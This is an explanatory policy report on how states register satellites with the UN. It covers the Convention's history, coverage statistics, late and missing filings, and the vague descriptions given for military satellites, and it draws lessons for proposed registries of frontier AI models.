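# What satellite registration compliance teaches about registries for advanced AI models

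## How does satellite registration work, and why compare it with AI?

Satellite registration is how states publicly record the objects they send into space. A state enters each satellite in its own list and then reports it to the United Nations, which has kept these reports since 1962 in the Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space, or UN Register. The Registration Convention, a treaty in force since 1976, requires its member states to report. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) maintains the Register. Governments and researchers are now discussing similar official databases for the most capable AI models, and the satellite register provides more than sixty years of evidence on how states behave when they have to report on a technology with military uses.

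### From the Cold War to the Registration Convention

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first satellite, in October 1957. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could put a weapon there too, and many people feared that a superpower would do so. In 1959 a UN committee recommended a registry of objects in space. The United States brought the idea to the General Assembly, which adopted it unanimously in December 1961, according to the State Department's *U.N. Registration of U.S. Space Launches* (1962), a memorandum for the White House declassified in 2018.

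The result was part B of resolution 1721, the UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1961). The Assembly called on states to provide information "promptly" on objects they launch "into orbit or beyond", and asked the Secretary-General to keep a public registry of that information. The resolution did not specify what information states should provide, and the only reason it gave for registration was a belief that the UN should be a focal point for cooperation in space. Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell (2018), in *Critical issues related to registration of space objects and transparency of space*, infer from the tensions of the time that the main reason was a need for transparency. It fits that reading that in July 1962 President Kennedy asked advisers to look into a ban on nuclear weapons in space that would rely on unilateral verification, as Black,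 Khan and Young record in their timeline. But the State Department memorandum shows that American officials also had a simpler motive. They wanted their space program to look open and peaceful, and hoped other countries would have to follow.

The United States filed first, on February 15, 1962, with a list of 72 objects, and then sent updates every two weeks. The Soviet Union followed on March 24 with everything from Sputnik 1 onward. American officials had designed their form to avoid revealing critical radio frequencies or the details of certain military launches. It listed only what was in orbit on the reporting date, so it left out military satellites with short missions. The Soviets and the press objected. By May the State Department had agreed to note short-lived and failed launches, but still not the dates on which objects came down.

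Registration then took on a legal function. In 1963 the General Assembly made a state's own registry the basis for jurisdiction and control over a space object (Masson-Zwaan, Martinez and colleagues, 2024, *The need to improve registration practices in the context of space traffic*). Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the founding agreement of space law, made this binding. The state that carries an object on its registry "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object", and another country that finds the object or a piece of it on its territory must return it. A separate convention of 1972 covers liability for damage that space objects cause. These rules all depend on knowing whose object it is, but the Outer Space Treaty contains no procedure for recording that.

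The General Assembly adopted the Registration Convention in November 1974, and it entered into force on September 15, 1976. Di Pippo, then UNOOSA's director, wrote in *Registration of Space Objects with the United Nations Secretary-General* (2016) that the drafters based the content of the filings on what states had already been sending voluntarily, so that governments could switch to the new system with little change in practice.

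As of June 2026, the Convention had 78 states parties, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on registration of objects launched into outer space*. The most recent is Malaysia, which joined in September 2025. Four international organizations, including the European Space Agency (ESA), have also accepted the Convention's obligations. The United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and France are all parties. Israel is not a party, and Iran signed in 1975 but never ratified.

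States outside the Convention can still file under the old resolution, as Croatia did in a submission that UNOOSA was processing in February 2026. Sources disagree on whether they must. UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), a study of national practice, treats registration as mandatory under the Convention and voluntary under the resolution. Jakhu and colleagues think the resolution has become customary law that binds every spacefaring state, because states have long followed it in the belief that they were obliged to.

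### Whose satellite is it?

The duty to register falls on the "launching State". The Convention defines this term broadly to include a state that launches an object or procures its launch, and a state whose territory or facility is used for the launch. International space law treats a company's space activities as those of its state. So if a company in one country pays to launch a satellite on a second country's rocket from a third country, all three countries may be launching States.

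When a satellite has more than one launching State, only one of them may register it. Article II requires them to decide jointly which one, and that state becomes the State of registry, which keeps jurisdiction and control. Article II has no rule for choosing a state if they cannot agree or never discuss the matter.

A satellite can also change owners in orbit. The Earth-observation satellite SPOT-7 went into orbit in June 2014, and Azerbaijan later bought it. Azerbaijan registered it under the resolution in October 2015; France registered it under the Convention a month later. Di Pippo counted 18 other objects with two registrations of this sort. When UNOOSA notices a duplicate, it tells both states and leaves the correction to them.

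States do not agree on what counts as a space object. The Convention's definition includes component parts, the launch vehicle and the launch vehicle's parts. On a plain reading, this covers spent rocket stages as well as the payload (the satellite or probe itself). France and the United States have registered rocket stages and some debris, but Russia registers only payloads and has defended this as lawful.

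### One satellite, two steps

Suppose an American company's communications satellite goes up on a commercial rocket from Florida. After the launch, the Department of Transportation office that oversees commercial launches sends the details to the State Department, which has maintained the US registry since 1977. The first step is to enter the satellite in that registry. In the second step, the State Department combines the entry with information from the Defense Department and NASA and sends a single list to UNOOSA in a *note verbale*, a formal diplomatic note. UNOOSA checks that the data make technical sense, contacts the sender if something looks wrong, and publishes the filing as a UN document in all the official languages.

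The company cannot file with the UN itself. UNOOSA accepts filings only through diplomatic channels, with a rare exception for international organizations, so that it can be sure where the information comes from. If a satellite operator sends a form directly, UNOOSA treats it as invalid and, where it can, refers the operator to the right national office. Di Pippo reports that such submissions covered 2 objects in 2006 and 24 in 2016.

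UNOOSA has little power over registration. It can query a figure, but in Di Pippo's view the UN should not judge whether a state's registration practice is lawful. Governments also largely control the national stage, since Article II lets the State of registry decide what its registry contains and how it is run. States do not always complete the steps in order. Austria reported its satellite TUGSAT-1 to the UN in May 2013, eleven weeks after launch, but did not establish the national registry, where the satellite should have been entered first, until August 2015.

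### What a state must report, and when

Article IV of the United Nations treaty text requires five items for each object:

- the name of the launching State or States;
- a designator or registration number;
- the date of launch, and the territory or location;
- the basic orbital parameters, which are the nodal period (the time between one northward crossing of the equator and the next), the inclination (the tilt of the orbit against the equator), the apogee (its highest point) and the perigee (its lowest);
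- the general function of the object.

This is enough to identify a satellite and who is responsible for it, but Masson-Zwaan and colleagues point out that the orbital figures are too coarse for calculating collisions and that states do not update them regularly. The list also does not include the owner's name, and a state can satisfy the last item with a very general phrase.

States must send the five items "as soon as practicable", but the Convention sets no deadline in days. There is a reasonable case for some flexibility, because when one rocket releases a hundred small satellites together, an operator may need weeks or months to identify its own. But the phrase also makes it hard to show that a filing is late, since a government can nearly always say that it was not practicable to file sooner. Some governments and the European Space Agency (ESA) have set firmer limits. Russian operators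 must submit their information within five days of launch, and the Russian space agency must register the object within seven days of receiving the application. China allows sixty days between national registration and the report to the UN. ESA's internal policy sets a limit of one month from launch, which Masson-Zwaan and colleagues call a rare example of a binding commitment to timely notification.

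The State of registry must also notify the UN, "to the greatest extent feasible and as soon as practicable", of registered objects that are no longer in Earth orbit. It need not give the date, although many states now do. According to Masson-Zwaan and colleagues, China does not report re-entries to the UN. The Convention requires very little between launch and re-entry. A state "may, from time to time" supply additional information, so it can leave a change of orbit, owner or use unreported without clearly breaching the Convention. In 2007 the General Assembly recommended that states report a change of ownership, but such recommendations are not binding.

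### The Register and the Online Index

The UN's official Register of space objects consists of what states have filed, published as a long series of UN documents. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) adds only administrative information, so a satellite that no state reports is not in the Register.

The Online Index, which UNOOSA created in 2001, is a searchable tool that links satellites to their registration documents. It also lists satellites that no state has registered and marks them with a color code. UNOOSA finds these in the US military's public catalog of tracked objects, ESA's database, online national registries, and sometimes news reports or operators' websites. The Index leaves out debris and other non-functional objects, even those that a state has registered. Calculating the share of satellites that are registered (about 85 percent, on UNOOSA's current figure) requires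 a source like the Index, because the register itself doesn't include unregistered satellites. In February 2026 the Index was offline while UNOOSA changed its website's infrastructure, according to UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*.

### Registering AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time, though legal definitions vary. Its developer produces it in a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A run's size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, such as additions and multiplications. Each operation is called a FLOP, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes a hundred million billion billion operations. A model registry is an official database in which developers must enter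 specified models or training runs.

Satellite and AI registries both ask the holder of a strategic technology to report on itself to an authority that often knows less than it does, when the holder may have commercial or military reasons to say little. The UN Register has operated under these conditions since the Cold War, as the few government satellites of its early years grew to more than 9,900 operational satellites in May 2024, many of them private. The technologies themselves are very different, since a satellite is a single object that others can see from the ground, while a model is a set of files that its owner can copy, alter or keep on a private server.

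Satellite registration and most proposed AI registries differ in structure mainly in who must report, and to whom. The Convention requires states to report to an international body that cannot inspect or fine them, while most proposals for AI registries would require companies to report to a government that can do both. An AI registry of that kind resembles the first step of satellite registration, in which operators report to their government, more than the second, in which governments report to the UN. Jakhu and colleagues note that governments generally impose the first duty through the licenses that operators need. The UN's record reflects both steps, so when a satellite is missing, one cannot tell from the Register alone whether the operator failed to inform its government or the government failed to inform the UN. That record is therefore a better guide to an international AI registry,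 in which states would file, than to a domestic one. It is also the closer guide for any model that a government trains for its own armed forces, since the state would again be reporting on itself.

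## How many satellites are missing or registered late, and why?

By most counts, states have registered about nine in ten of the satellites launched since 1957. The share has fallen over the decades, and UNOOSA's latest figure, from February 2026, is about 85 percent. Researchers who checked the unregistered satellites individually mostly found accidental omissions, disagreement about who should file, and filings that had not arrived yet. Few cases looked deliberate, although the researchers' lists would not include a satellite that a state had successfully hidden.

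### Coverage since 1976

Measuring coverage requires comparing the filings with a separate list of what went into orbit. In *The 1976 Registration Convention*, Perek (1998) extended a UN count from 1987 by checking governments' announcements against launch data from COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research. The most detailed count for launches up to the end of 2016 is in *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*, an online update by McDowell, Jakhu and Jasani to their 2018 article. The later totals all come from UNOOSA sources, including its Online Index and the slides for its *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025).

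| Date of count | Launches covered | Launched | Registered | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1987 | September 1976 to October 1986 | 1,474 | 1,438 | 97.6% | UN report, in Perek |
| End of 1997 | November 1986 to December 1996 | 1,297 | 1,225 | 94.5% | Perek |
| December 2017 | 1957 to 2016 | 7,575 | 7,106 | 93.8% | McDowell and colleagues |
| November 2023 | 1957 to 2023 | almost 17,000 | 15,550 | about 92% | UNOOSA |
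| June 2024 | 1957 to 2024 | about 18,500 | about 16,500 | about 89% | Masson-Zwaan and colleagues |
| September 2025 | 1957 to 2025 | about 21,750 | about 19,928 | about 91.5% | UNOOSA |
| February 2026 | 1957 to 2026 | not given | not given | about 85% | UNOOSA |

The first two rows each cover about a decade of launches, while the others go back to Sputnik, so a bad recent year affects their percentages less. Perek's figures by launch date show that registration declined early and steadily. States left 0.9 percent of the payloads from 1976 to 1980 unregistered, then 3.1, 5.1 and 8.6 percent in the next three five-year periods. Perek called the increase "alarming" and noted that a collision in orbit had already involved a working satellite that was unregistered at the time.

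Most of the gaps that Perek found belonged to states and organizations outside the Convention. By 2017 non-membership explained much less. Jakhu and colleagues found 326 payloads launched before 2014 that were still missing, and assigned 114 of them to the United States, 34 to China and 27 to Russia, all of which are parties. (The American total includes 32 early satellites that had re-entered before the UN first asked for registration in 1961.)

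Registration coverage also varies by orbit. In *Registration of geostationary satellites by the United Nations*, Lala (2008) found that about 15 percent of geostationary satellites launched by the end of 2007 were unregistered. These satellites stay above a fixed point on the equator, and many carry commercial communications. The unregistered ones belonged mainly to commercial operators and to states outside the Convention.

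### Why UNOOSA gives both 88 and 91.5 percent for 2025

UNOOSA reported coverage of approximately 88 percent on its website in July 2025 and approximately 91.5 percent in its slides that September. It does not explain the difference, but probably nobody had updated the website. UNOOSA had published the same sentence, including the 88 percent figure, in July 2024, and registrations rose by about 3,400 between the June 2024 and September 2025 counts. The older figure was roughly right when it first appeared, since the June 2024 count gives 89 percent.

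Publication delays might explain some of the gap. In late July 2025 UNOOSA was still processing 20 submissions, four of them American. If the slides included filings that UNOOSA had received but not yet published, they would show a higher share. Different definitions probably do not explain the gap, because both figures cover working spacecraft and leave out debris and empty rocket stages. The September figure is better for 2025 because it comes with the underlying numbers.

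The February 2026 figure of 85 percent comes without counts, so it is hard to say how much of the drop is real. If about 25,000 objects had been launched by then, about 3,750 would be unregistered, twice as many as in the September slides. A change that large within months is plausible because the United States dominates the Register. It accounted for 9,621 of the roughly 16,500 registered objects in June 2024, according to Masson-Zwaan and colleagues. The publication date of a single large American filing could probably change worldwide coverage by a percentage point or more.

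### How late filing distorts the count

In July 2017, Jakhu and colleagues could find registrations for only 35 percent of the 226 payloads launched in 2015, 15 percent of the 221 launched in 2016, and none of the 151 launched by then in 2017. By December, UNOOSA had added recent American, Russian and Chinese data to its public database, and only 60 payloads from 2016 were still missing. Coverage of that year's launches had risen from 15 percent to roughly 73 percent. At least some of the original gap was due to UNOOSA's delay in publishing, not to states' noncompliance.

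The cutoff date matters for the same reason. Using the filings available in July 2017, Jakhu and colleagues found that 94.6 percent of payloads launched by the end of 2014 were registered, but only 92 percent when they included launches up to April 2016. They preferred the earlier cutoff because they wanted to separate satellites that states register late from those they never register. A rate that includes launches up to the present mixes the two, and it will fall whenever launches speed up, even if every state files as promptly as before.

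States registered a record 2,636 objects with the UN in 2025, in line with the pace of the preceding counts. About 4,510 objects were launched that year, according to UN data reported by the news site The Gentle Light. *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (2026) gives a similar count from the Satellite Industry Association, which found that 4,434 satellites reached Earth orbit in 2025, 65 percent more than the year before. The UN launch count should be slightly higher because it also includes probes, landers, crewed spacecraft and space station parts.

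The UN series on objects launched into space comes from the Online Index, which includes unregistered satellites. Our World in Data's *Annual number of objects launched into space* (2026), which charts the series, says the data cover only about 88 percent of launches. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because 88 percent was UNOOSA's figure for the share of satellites that states had registered. If the series missed 12 percent of launches, the true total for 2025 would be above 5,000, which does not fit the industry count.

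States registered 2,636 satellites in 2025, while 4,510 were launched, so the backlog grew by around 1,900 in one year. This does not mean that states registered 58 percent of the satellites launched that year, because many of the registrations were for satellites launched earlier. States could also hardly have registered satellites launched in late December by the end of the year.

### How researchers sorted the 469 missing payloads

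Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell listed the payloads that had reached orbit since October 1957 by comparing the US military's public catalog of tracked objects with published information and astronomical observations. They checked the list against the UN filings, which McDowell, an astrophysicist, had been compiling and correcting since the 1990s. For every payload without a filing, they named the state that should probably have registered it, usually the owner's, and gave a suspected reason for the omission.

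Some of this took judgment. *Complications*, McDowell's notes on the method, describes 52 borderline cases among about 6,500 satellites. They include packages of cremated remains attached to rocket stages, and EXPRESS, a German satellite that the US catalog never listed. Japan launched EXPRESS in 1995, and it must have circled the Earth several times, because people later found where it had come down in Ghana. Such cases are less than one percent of all payloads and hardly affect coverage, but they matter more within a group of 469.

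*Unregistered Satellites*, the table that accompanies the online update, gives these suspected reasons for launches to the end of 2016:

| Suspected reason | Payloads | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | 140 | 31 small Chinese satellites; 21 American payloads launched in September and December 2013 |
| Considered out of scope | 87 | 43 instrument packages and subsatellites; 32 American satellites that re-entered before the 1961 resolution |
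| Disputed responsibility | 76 | 42 satellites of INTELSAT and INMARSAT; 14 of the European Union's Galileo navigation satellites |
| Non-participation | 66 | 45 payloads of states and territories that had never registered anything, such as Iran, Singapore and Taiwan |
| Overdue filing | 63 | 21 Chinese and 15 Israeli payloads |
| Probable deliberate omission | 20 | 6 failed Soviet planetary probes stuck in Earth orbit; 2 Soviet weapons tests in 1966 |
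| Unexplained | 17 | 7 Italian and 4 Dutch payloads |

Accidental omissions often come in blocks. Eleven of them are Soviet satellites from July and August 1970, and McDowell suspects that a single registration document went missing on its way to the UN. ESA forgot to register any of the six payloads it launched in 2011 and 2012. When a whole document is missing, the omission should be easy to fix once somebody notices it. Jakhu and colleagues propose that UNOOSA alert states to apparent omissions and let outside experts report them. States have already registered many satellites they had previously omitted. Canada and France had registered all of theirs by the time McDowell revised the list, and Spain and South Korea registered their outstanding ones in 1996.

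The out-of-scope cases are mostly disagreements about what counts as a satellite. Non-participation is partly due to states not joining the Registration Convention, which had only 76 parties at the start of 2025, compared with 116 for the Outer Space Treaty, according to UNOOSA's *From Strategy to Action*. But some parties to the Convention have also launched satellites without ever registering one.

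The states' explanations resemble the researchers' guesses. When UNOOSA interviewed governments in 2023, some said they had no duty to register a satellite because they were not parties, because students had built it, or because it had already re-entered. Others had expected another state to file, or were still waiting for information from the operator. The interviews were anonymous, but an official who knew of a deliberate omission would have had little reason to mention it.

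### Is concealment really rare?

Twenty of the 469 missing payloads, about 4 percent, are classed as deliberate omissions, which suggests that states seldom leave satellites out on purpose. This classification relies on guesses about motive, some of which could be wrong. The accidental category includes four American military satellites whose entry has a question mark in the table. If those four and all 17 unexplained cases were deliberate, the total would be 41, still under a tenth of the missing payloads. Adding the 31 small Chinese satellites would bring it to 72, or 15 percent. Even on these fairly suspicious assumptions, concealment explains only a minority of the satellites that outsiders know to be missing.

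The bigger problem is that the count covers only objects on the list of launches. A satellite that outsiders have never detected is not on that list, so it cannot be counted as missing from the Register. PROWLER, a rumored secret American satellite from 1990, is among the 469 only because people outside government worked out that it probably existed. Objects can also be left out without any secrecy. In 2019 a small satellite released about 100 "sprites" that were too small to track. They appear in no reference list, and no state registered them.

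The other way is to register the satellite under a misleading description, since the count treats any entry as a registration. Two classified American spacecraft are on the list of deliberate omissions because the United States cataloged them as debris and did not register them. Four others in the same series count as registered, although their entries describe them only as debris. Vague or misleading entries for military satellites are common.

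The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that states rarely leave out a satellite that others can see. They may have little to gain from doing so, since outsiders can identify the breach, and a vague entry hides the satellite's purpose while still counting as a registration.

### Satellites that no state will register

The 76 disputed payloads are a different sort of failure, because everyone knows they exist. Many belonged to INTELSAT, an intergovernmental organization headquartered in the United States that operated communications satellites. An American company, COMSAT, ran its early operations, and the United States registered all of INTELSAT's satellites until 1981, when the registrations stopped. Jakhu and colleagues found 28 unregistered INTELSAT satellites launched between 1981 and 1998.

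Under Article VII of the Convention, an international organization can take on the Convention's duties only by formally declaring that it accepts them. INTELSAT never did, so it had no registry. The United States nevertheless appears to have considered the satellites INTELSAT's sole responsibility. Jakhu and colleagues see a case for holding the host country responsible instead. On that reading, the United States should have registered at least 15 of the satellites and agreed with France on who would register the other 13, which French Ariane rockets had launched. Article VII also requires member states to make sure that their organization issues the declaration, which INTELSAT's members failed to do.

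INTELSAT has since given way to a private company, Intelsat, whose satellites the United States registers. Most of the 28 old INTELSAT satellites no longer work, but all were still in orbit, with no State of registry, when Jakhu and colleagues wrote. A State could simply have registered them on INTELSAT's behalf, as France agreed to do temporarily for EUTELSAT, a European satellite organization that was also not yet able to register its own satellites. France told the United Nations that this applied even to EUTELSAT satellites launched from other countries on foreign rockets.

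The dispute over two other communications satellites, NSS-6 and NSS-7, arose from the terms of their sale. New Skies Satellites, a Dutch company, bought them from the American manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Arianespace launched both from French territory in 2002, and New Skies formally took delivery once they were in orbit. The Netherlands accepted responsibility for their operation under the Outer Space Treaty but refused to register them, arguing that New Skies had only received them in orbit.

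Jakhu and colleagues disagree. New Skies had procured the satellites and their launches, and its press releases at launch described the satellites as its own. Jakhu and colleagues think this made the Netherlands a launching State, whatever the contract said about delivery. Several years later the Netherlands reported both satellites as part of its national registry, but it did so under a general information-sharing article of the Outer Space Treaty and made a point of saying that they were not registered with the UN.

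France did not register them either. A clause in its launch contracts leaves registration to the customer's state, so France could regard the matter as settled. In *Complications*, McDowell eventually assigned both satellites to France, arguing that a launching state that did not want the responsibility should have made sure someone else took it, but invited suggestions for a better answer.

Since Article II has no rule for breaking such a deadlock, Jakhu and colleagues suggest giving the launch vehicle operator the primary duty to register. That would give a clear answer in most cases, but because the State of registry keeps jurisdiction and control, a country could end up legally in charge of a satellite that a foreign company operates. Some states with launch sites told UNOOSA that they had reluctantly accepted a "registration of last resort" to avoid leaving an "orphan satellite". They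 also said that concern about liability had led many states to settle before launch who would register the satellite.

Often the states involved never discuss which of them should register a satellite. *Registration of large constellations and megaconstellations* (2022), a background paper by the UN Secretariat, gives several reasons. A government may not know that one of its companies has bought a launch, or it may choose not to raise the question. A company may also tell one state that another will take responsibility, without the second state's knowledge. Some launch providers now ask their customers for documents showing which state will register the satellite. A frontier AI model could also go unregistered if a company based in one country trained it in a data center in another, unless the registry's rules said who must file by default.

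### Delays of ten years or more

Jakhu and colleagues found that states usually register a satellite within one to two years of launch, if they register it at all. States took ten years or longer to register about 140 satellites. They made many of these filings after 2003, when the UN and its members began pressing for better practice. In July 2014, for example, Luxembourg filed for 16 objects, some of them launched as early as 1988. The United States registered a secret military satellite, USA 72, after 24 years and still left out its orbit. Such filings make the registry more complete and settle who is responsible, but they don't help anyone who wanted to know about the satellite while it was new.

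States can notify the UN much faster when they want to. Perek found that ordinary announcements in the 1990s took between one month and more than a year, and thought that states were generally filing "as soon as convenient". But when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 1402 fell out of orbit on February 7, 1983, the Soviet Union notified the UN the same day, and the UN published the notice two days later. The comparison is a little unfair, since a re-entry notice concerns one satellite and an ordinary filing may cover months of launches, but it does show that the diplomatic channel does not in itself cause the long delays.

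UNOOSA also adds some delay. In July 2014 Russia submitted its April launches, and the UN published them in November. On February 23, 2026, UNOOSA was processing 24 submissions, five of which, from China, Germany, Italy, Japan and Pakistan, were already on its list in July 2025. UNOOSA's *Notifications from States & Organizations* (2026) marks 25 of the 28 Convention filings on the 2026 list as still in process. Checks, translation and queries to the sender all take time, so UNOOSA's staff may not always be at fault. A reader of the Register cannot tell whether a state has failed to file or UNOOSA is still processing its filing.

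### Large constellations

Most satellites now belong to constellations, groups of satellites that work together, and companies launch many of them dozens at a time. Governments and UNOOSA must still handle each satellite separately because the Convention provides for registering single objects, not groups. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues advise against changing that, since each satellite needs its own identity if it causes damage or someone recovers a piece of it.

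The rapid growth in satellite launches had not lowered registration coverage by the end of 2021. The United Nations paper counted about 4,980 satellites launched since the start of 2015, two thirds of them in constellations of a hundred or more. States had registered 93 percent of the satellites in constellations of 100 to 1,000, and 94 percent of those in larger ones. Only two constellations planned to exceed 1,000 satellites had launched in large numbers by then: Starlink, which belongs to the American company SpaceX, with 1,944 satellites, and the British OneWeb, with 394. The American and British governments began filing more often and switched to spreadsheets.

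That result depends heavily on two experienced governments and may not hold for others. The same paper reports that some states register their other satellites but leave out those in large constellations, and that some governments whose companies plan constellations do not seem to have suitable laws. The volume has also grown, with more than seven times as many satellites launched in 2025 alone as in the first five years that the Perek figures cover. When Masson-Zwaan and colleagues described UNOOSA's work in 2024, the office was still typing data from diplomatic notes into its database, though it had started building an online platform to replace this process.

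Batch launches also cause a delay that no government can avoid, because someone must first match each tracked object to a satellite. For Starlink and OneWeb this added only days or weeks.

### Entries that go out of date

A registration mostly describes a satellite as it was shortly after launch. Perek pointed out that the orbital figures become obsolete with every maneuver, and that natural forces also change the orbit gradually. The Convention leaves later updates to each state's discretion, so a state can register every satellite on time and still have largely outdated entries.

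States must report when a registered object is no longer in orbit, but many do not. Fewer than a third of the Convention parties that took part in UNOOSA's 2023 study said they send such notices or will do so. Some of the others had not yet had a satellite re-enter, so the true rate of non-compliance is lower than this figure suggests. States without their own tracking equipment said they had trouble keeping up with changes because they depend on operators for updates.

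In other cases the state certainly knows what happened to its satellite but doesn't fully report it. In January 2007 China destroyed its own weather satellite FY-1C in a weapons test. Jakhu and colleagues found that China had never told the UN that the satellite was gone or that the test had created debris. A year later the United States shot down one of its own satellites and reported that it was no longer in orbit, but gave no reason. China's domestic rules require an operator to amend its national registration within sixty days if a satellite breaks up, stops working, changes orbit or re-enters. The Chinese government may therefore have a fairly current list that it does not share with the UN.

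### Do deadlines help?

Several countries have tried to make up for the Convention's lack of a deadline. In UNOOSA's study, operators had between 14 days and three months after launch to give their governments the necessary information. The governments then reported to the UN case by case or at set intervals, ranging from monthly to annual. A satellite launched just after an annual filing can therefore go unreported to the UN for a year, even if the operator meets its deadline.

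Whether a filing is late depends on when the deadline starts. China's 2001 rule sets a sixty-day limit for reporting a satellite to the UN, counted from national registration rather than launch. In December 2017 the list of overdue filings still included 21 Chinese payloads, because the latest Chinese data covered launches only up to August 2016. China might not have broken its own rule, but this is hard to check because outsiders cannot easily see when a satellite entered the national registry.

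ESA's one-month limit starts at launch, which makes it easier to check. It also applies when a satellite's status changes. According to Masson-Zwaan and colleagues, the mission's manager must report the planned date and orbit internally six months before launch, send the actual details immediately after launch, report later changes without delay, and give six months' notice of an expected re-entry. ESA introduced this policy in 2014, after the two years in which it had forgotten to register anything. However, it had registered only 77 objects by June 2024, so its procedure has never been tested on a constellation as large as Starlink.

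One state, which UNOOSA's anonymized study does not name, enters satellites in its national registry before launch. The government makes the entry when it authorizes the satellite, while the operator still needs its permission. After launch, the operator only has to supply the actual orbit and other final details, and the government files with the UN about two weeks after receiving them. That figure is the state's own and excludes the time the operator takes to find its satellite and send the data. Still, this approach moves much of the paperwork to before launch, and the government knows about the satellite even if the operator never sends the final data. An AI registry could similarly have developers report their name, the data center and the planned amount of computation before a training run, then add the actual figures afterward.

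## What do states disclose about military satellites?

States register most of their military satellites, usually with a name, a launch date and some information about the orbit. They rarely reveal what the satellite does. The Registration Convention requires a statement of each object's "general function" but doesn't define the term, so a state can meet the requirement with a phrase that would fit almost any satellite. Some entries also contain incorrect information.

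### No military exemption, and no definition

The Convention covers every object that a state launches into orbit or beyond, whoever owns it, and has no exception for national security. But when UNOOSA interviewed governments in 2023, some said they regard military and intelligence satellites as "deniable" and think they do not have to register them. Others said they report such satellites because registration builds confidence between states. The study does not name the governments, so it is unclear whether the first group includes a major space power. If it does, that government seldom acts on this belief, since researchers found few deliberate omissions among the satellites they knew about.

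Article IV has no list of general functions, and the UN has no clear authority to dispute what a state reports. Jakhu and colleagues give the example of a satellite that North Korea launched in December 2012. Six weeks later, North Korea told the UN that the satellite was "for surveying crops, forest resources and natural disasters". The UN seems to have recorded this without inquiry, although other states could argue that Security Council resolutions prohibited the launch. Jakhu and colleagues think the satellite belonged in the Register anyway, because registration doesn't make a launch lawful. They want objective international criteria for "general function", so that states can't each decide what the term means.

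### What four countries write

Jakhu and colleagues compared the wording that different governments use:

| State | Satellite | General function as filed | What the satellite is |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A satellite launched in August 2013 | "practical applications and uses of space technology such as weather or communications" | Photographic reconnaissance |
| Soviet Union | Military satellites in general | "Investigation of the upper atmosphere and outer space" | Various |
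| Russia | Meridian, November 2010 | "assignments on behalf of the Ministry of Defence" | Military communications |
| China | Yaogan 19, November 2013 | "remote sensing" | Military reconnaissance |
| France | Elisa satellites | "Microsatellite d'écoute" (listening microsatellite) | Electronic intelligence |

The American phrase is the least informative of those now in use. Jakhu and colleagues call it a "bare-faced prevarication". It could describe a television satellite as well as a spy satellite, and its two examples suggest uses other than reconnaissance.

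The United States still uses the phrase about weather and communications. It is code C, one of only five function codes in the US filing for March and April 2025, published in the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2025). Of the 173 objects that the United States listed as launched in March and still in orbit, all but one, a Dragon capsule, have code C. They include Starlink satellites, NASA's space telescope SPHEREx and twelve satellites named only USA 487 to USA 498. SPHEREx would fit better under code B, for research and exploration of outer space. American officials therefore seem to use C as a default rather than as a cover story for spy satellites, but a reader learns equally little either way. The names are more useful, because the United States gives "USA" numbers to its military and intelligence satellites.

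Russia discloses that a satellite is for its Defense Ministry but not what the satellite does. In 2025 it filed the same wording about the ministry for two very different satellites, so nobody could tell from the stated functions which one to worry about. *COSMOS 2584*, a page in an online satellite catalog, identifies the first, Cosmos-2584, as part of GLONASS, Russia's equivalent of GPS. The second, Cosmos-2588, went into an orbit lined up with that of USA 338, which is thought to be an American spy satellite. Breaking Defense's *Russia's new Cosmos satellite orbiting near US sat piques ASAT fears* (2025) reports that US Space Command confirmed Russia had put a satellite near an American government one. The Space Review links Cosmos-2588 to a suspected Russian anti-satellite program.

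China does the reverse, stating a satellite's function but not its user. It gives the function of Yaogan 19 as remote sensing, which is what *Yaogan* means in Chinese. Orbital Focus, a website that follows military launches, infers from the orbits that some Yaogan satellites carry cameras and others radar, and that some probably intercept radio signals. A United Nations filing (2014) also lists remote sensing as the function of another Chinese satellite, Tianhui 1-02, and gives its orbit as circular at 500 km. China sometimes leaves out the orbit too. The United Nations' *Registration data on space objects launched by China* (2019) lists Gaofen 3's function as "Earth observation" and its owner as "China", but leaves the four orbital figures blank. *Unregistered Satellites* listed Gaofen 3 among the accidental omissions in 2017, but China had at least registered it by 2019.

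The French entry discloses the most of the group, since it shows that the satellites listen to something. Jakhu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no party had ever described an object as having a military function. That is no longer quite true, because UNOOSA's 2023 list of wordings includes "Military communication".

### Orbits that the satellite soon left

An accurate orbit can partly make up for a vague description of a satellite's function. Satellites that photograph the ground in detail usually fly low, for example, while many communications satellites are in geostationary orbit. The orbit also helps trackers confirm that the satellite they are observing is the registered one.

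Jakhu and colleagues found the required orbital figures for 6,041 of the 6,586 registered satellites they examined, or 92 percent. Of the other 545, 237 were American and 45 were Russian or Soviet. Another 81 were geostationary satellites of other countries, whose approximate orbit is obvious, and 156 were in deep space or leaving Earth orbit. The remaining 26 belonged to other countries, and the reason for the omission is unknown. The United States also omits the orbits of some civilian payloads that re-entered before the reporting date, so the American figure isn't a count of secret satellites.

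A state can also register an orbit that the satellite occupied only briefly. The United States listed USA 197, a military satellite launched in 2007, in an orbit of 918 by 36,319 km. The satellite passed through that orbit while still attached to its Delta 4 rocket, but the two were in a very different orbit when they separated a few hours later. Jakhu and colleagues describe this as standard practice for classified American payloads.

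McDowell had explained the method on the website of his newsletter, Jonathan's Space Report (2001), to clarify a criticism he had made in the newsletter. His example was a typical launch to geostationary orbit. The rocket first reaches a low "parking orbit" at about 200 km. Its third stage then pushes the satellite into a long ellipse that rises to 35,780 km, where the satellite fires its own engine to make the orbit circular. For civilian launches, the United States registered the second stage, the third stage and the satellite in three different orbits. For many classified launches, it registered all three in the parking orbit, where they were still attached to each other.

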